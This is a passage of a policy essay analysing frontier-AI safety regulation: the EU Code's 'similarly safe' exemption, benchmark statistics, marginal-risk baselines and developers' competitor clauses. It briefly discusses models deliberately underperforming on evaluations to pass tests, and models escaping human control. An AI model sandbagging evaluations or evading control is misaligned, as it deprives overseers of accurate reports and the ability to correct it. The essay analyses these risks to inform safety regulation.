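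At least one large developer's policy allows it to use the rule. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "similarly safe or safer" status as a reason for not updating a model's report after six months, but doesn't name a reference model, a benchmark or a margin. Outsiders may struggle to learn how often companies rely on the rule, because companies that do don't have to publish a summary of their report.

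### How much higher is "no higher"?

The Code doesn't quantify "negligible". It also lets companies disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk, but doesn't define "material". A negligible margin of error lets the new model score slightly above the reference. But the Code also calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error and missing information, and that would require the new model to score below the reference.

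Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and the reference model gets 50% of them right. If the two models' chance errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them is about 10 percentage points either way. A company could defend any of these readings:

| Reading of the rule | Highest score that passes | Chance that an equally capable model passes | Chance that a model 10 points more capable passes |
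|---|---|---|---|
| The new model may score higher by up to the chance error | About 60% | 97.5% | About 48% |
| The new model's measured score may not be higher | 50% | About 50% | About 2% |
| The new model must score lower by more than the chance error | About 40% | 2.5% | Almost 0% |

The most lenient reading repeats the mistake of treating "no significant difference" as proof of similarity. It also rewards a company for using a small benchmark, because with 50 questions the new model could score almost 20 points higher than its reference and still pass. The strictest reading would reject nearly every model that is exactly as capable as its reference, and requiring models to pass on several benchmarks would reject even more of them.

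A regulator could avoid both problems by requiring a noninferiority test with a stated margin. Suppose the margin is 2 points and two equally capable models give different results on 20% of the questions. The company would then need about 5,250 independent questions for a 90% chance of passing. With 500 questions, it would have the same chance only if the margin were about 6.5 points. "Light-weight" benchmarks of that size therefore can't show that an increase is negligible unless the regulator is willing to treat increases of up to about 6.5 points as negligible.

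### Light benchmarks and assay sensitivity

A model passes this test by scoring low, so half-hearted testing or deliberate underperformance would help it pass. The European Commission has partly addressed this by requiring companies to run the benchmarks to the Code's general standard for evaluations. That standard requires methods that bring out a model's full abilities and reduce the risk of deliberate underperformance. Testers must try at least as hard as the people likely to misuse the model.

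The Code does not require any evidence that the benchmark could have detected a more dangerous model. If the reference and the new model both score 98%, the test may be too easy to show a difference between them. As a positive control, the company could run the same benchmark on a model known to be more capable than the reference, and the AI Office could disregard the result if that model didn't score clearly higher. Most developers have a suitable model, because they often release a large model and several smaller ones.

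Risk also depends on more than ability. Two models with equal biology scores can differ greatly in how easily a user can persuade them to answer, and loss of control depends on both what a model can do and what it tends to do. On a benchmark that counts refusals of dangerous requests, a lower score would be worse. The rule therefore leaves safeguards and tendencies mainly to the condition on known differences, which is the easiest condition to meet by not looking for differences.

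### Can an exempt model become a reference?

The Code doesn't directly settle whether a model that used the shortcut can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, small increases in risk can add up, as they do in biocreep.

A company could argue that a model exempt from outside evaluation can still become a reference. A reference released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, which includes outside evaluation. But the exemption is part of the section on outside evaluation, so on this view a company that properly skips outside evaluation has still completed everything the Code requires.

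Another passage supports the opposite reading. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find a new reference or to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment for the newer model. That wording implies that an exempt model has not completed the full assessment, so it couldn't be a reference. The signatories also agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing risk. I think this reading is better than the company's, but a company's lawyers could reasonably disagree.

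If exempt models can become references, small increases can add up over successive releases. Suppose the AI Office treats an increase of 2 points on a benchmark as negligible. Ten releases could then raise the score by 20 points without any outside evaluation. If exempt models can't become references, none can score more than 2 points above a model that went through the full process. The Commission could clarify whether they can in one sentence, similar to the US rule that a device changed under a pre-approved plan can't become the predicate for a later device.

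The Code uses a simpler comparison for security. A company doesn't have to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than one that anybody can already download. This makes sense when the downloadable model is better at everything, since a thief would gain nothing. But the Code doesn't specify how to rank two models when one is better at programming and the other at virology.

### Baselines before and after AI

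Outside the EU rule, developers usually discuss such comparisons in terms of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper, describes two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

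The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with the internet alone, 20% can with the best existing model, and 21% can with a new one. The new model's success rate is 16 percentage points above the pre-AI baseline but only 1 point above the post-AI baseline.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make risk grow exponentially, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If every release adds 10% to the risk already present, five releases add 61%, ten add 159% and twenty add 573%. Five companies that each release four models a year would reach twenty in the first year. Not every release adds risk, and one that is no more useful to attackers than existing models may add very little.

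A percentage increase also doesn't show how much harm each step adds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 100,000 people starts at 0.3% and rises by 10% at each step. The first step adds 30 expected deaths a year, and the twentieth adds about 183.

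This drift differs from biocreep in drugs and devices because frontier models accumulate, whereas a patient usually takes the new drug instead of the old one. An attacker can use several models at once, and a downloadable model stays available after its developer has replaced it.

### Lowering safeguards because a rival has

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined the safety policies that 13 AI developers had published by October 2025. The researchers work at GovAI, a London research organisation, and one of them helped draft the EU Code. They found that at least six companies compared their models, explicitly or implicitly, with those of competitors. Four of the policies are the clearest:

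| Company and date of policy | Situation | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own required safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and urging the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, but keep them stronger than the other developer's |
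| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models have similar abilities and weaker security | Adjust its recommended level of security |
| Meta, February 2025 | A catastrophe would be possible without "this particular model" | Treat the model as below its critical threshold |

Under its policy, Microsoft compares a new model with other tools, including downloadable models. Amazon's policy refers to "existing tools", which might include other companies' models.

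The table describes these policies as of 2025, and companies revise them often. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for hacking ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI's clause sets the most conditions. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company promises to confirm rigorously that the risk has changed, to announce any adjustment, and to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the rival, which prevents it from setting a new low but still allows a large drop in protection. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 60%, OpenAI could drop to 61% and still keep this promise.

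Meta's test has a logical flaw. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, either of which would let a terrorist build a weapon. If one model were unavailable, the terrorist could use the other, so neither is necessary for the attack and both could pass. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who got cancer after exposure to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused it. Each mine's operator could truthfully say that its own precautions would have changed nothing, but some courts would hold all of them liable anyway.

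### Does matching a rival add no risk?

The companies' argument is strong. If anyone can get the same help from a rival's model, strict safeguards may block legitimate researchers without preventing any attacks. They also take time and money, and customers who leave for a less careful company may use a more dangerous product. Some other industries use relative standards too. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. Unlike that principle, a competitor clause lets a company become less safe than it was.

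A company that cites a rival's model to justify weakening its own safeguards has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that weakening its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. If it has an independent 80% chance of being right about each, it has only a 51% chance of being right about all three. Even 80% may be optimistic, because companies can be unsure about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed a threshold, and it knows much less about other companies' models.

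The claim about total risk depends on what attackers do after a refusal. Suppose 100 would-be attackers a year ask company A's model for help and it refuses them all, while company B's model would help any of them. If all 100 switch to B's model, A's safeguards stop none of them. If only 40 switch, because the others don't know about B's model or can't run it, A's safeguards stop 60 people. Removing those safeguards would raise the number who get help from 40 to 100. Attackers might also combine two models with different strengths, so even those who already use B's model would gain from access to A's.

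The argument hardly works for accidents. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms its own users, and a second one with the same fault harms a different group. Loss of control is similar. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%.

The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* illustrates the objection with a hypothetical virus laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. On its own, that laboratory has about an 11% chance of starting one within a year. If nine others are just as careless, the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 70%, and closing this one would lower it to 66%. Its marginal risk has fallen from 11 percentage points to 4, although it is as dangerous as before. A rule based on marginal risk becomes more lenient as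 the rest of the industry becomes more reckless.

A company that claims its release changes nothing is making a noninferiority claim, so it should bear the burden of proof. An uplift trial could test this by giving one group all the existing models and another group those plus the new one. If 20% of people in both groups succeeded, ruling out an increase of 5 percentage points would take about 1,350 people per group, far more than the 153 in the laboratory trial. Companies are unlikely to run a trial of that size before every change to their safeguards, so in practice they would rely on judgement.

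Unilateral restraint may still achieve little in some cases, particularly once a dangerous model is available for download, but that is a reason for rules that bind every company. Anthropic acknowledges this in its clause by promising to press for regulation, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for both collective action by the leading developers and government intervention. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the alternative, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

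### Keeping the baseline still

A fixed pre-AI baseline stops the standard from drifting. Some developers already use one for part of their work. Under its governance framework, OpenAI assesses whether a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical weapons compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic uses the tools available in 2023. The two-year difference matters because GPT-4 came out in March 2023. A regulator would need to choose one date for all developers.

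Researchers can also estimate a pre-AI baseline without running a trial. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks attacks such as phishing and ransomware into steps, then estimates the risk first with no significant use of AI and then with every attacker making full use of it. The weakness of this method is the constancy assumption, because old attack rates become less relevant as defences, targets and criminals change, and nobody can observe today's world without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that loss of control has no such baseline, because the risk doesn't exist without AI. A regulator has to set an absolute limit for that risk.

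Comparing each model separately with the pre-AI world can also miss risks that add up across models, which a cap on total risk would cover. The table applies each approach to five proposed releases in two cases. In the first, each model is more useful to attackers than the last, so attackers all switch to the newest one and total risk rises by 10% with each release. In the second, the five models are equally risky, and each adds 10% of the original risk.

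| Rule | Attackers switch to the best model | Risks add up across models |
|---|---|---|
| Each release may add up to 10% to current risk | All five approved, risk up 61% | All five approved, risk up 50% |
| Each model alone may add up to 10% to pre-AI risk | One approved, risk up 10% | All five approved, risk up 50% |
| Total risk may rise up to 30% above pre-AI risk | Two approved, risk up 21% | Three approved, risk up 30% |

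The cap is the only rule that limits total risk in both cases, but it is the hardest to apply. Someone has to measure the total, and experts' estimates of catastrophic risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Someone also has to divide the permitted risk among companies. If the regulator approved models in order of application, the first companies would use up the allowance and later ones would have to be almost harmless. A single downloadable model could exceed the cap permanently.

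Reporting both baselines takes much less effort. In the first case above, the fifth developer would report that its model adds 10% to current risk and that total risk is now 61% above the pre-AI level. The release could still go ahead, but the accumulated risk would be visible. At present, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers use different baselines and share none, so total risk could rise without anyone detecting it. The AI Office is well placed to keep a running total for Europe because it receives the signatories' reports, which must describe any material change in the wider risk landscape.

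A regulator could start by requiring both the pre-AI and post-AI figures and using the pre-AI one to decide which safeguards a model needs. A company would then have to protect a dangerous model properly even if a rival had not. The post-AI figure would still help the regulator decide what to do first, since tightening safeguards on the model most helpful to attackers prevents more harm than tightening them on one they have no reason to use. The regulator would need better estimates of total risk before setting a cap, except where the increase is so large that it is unacceptable under all the rough estimates.
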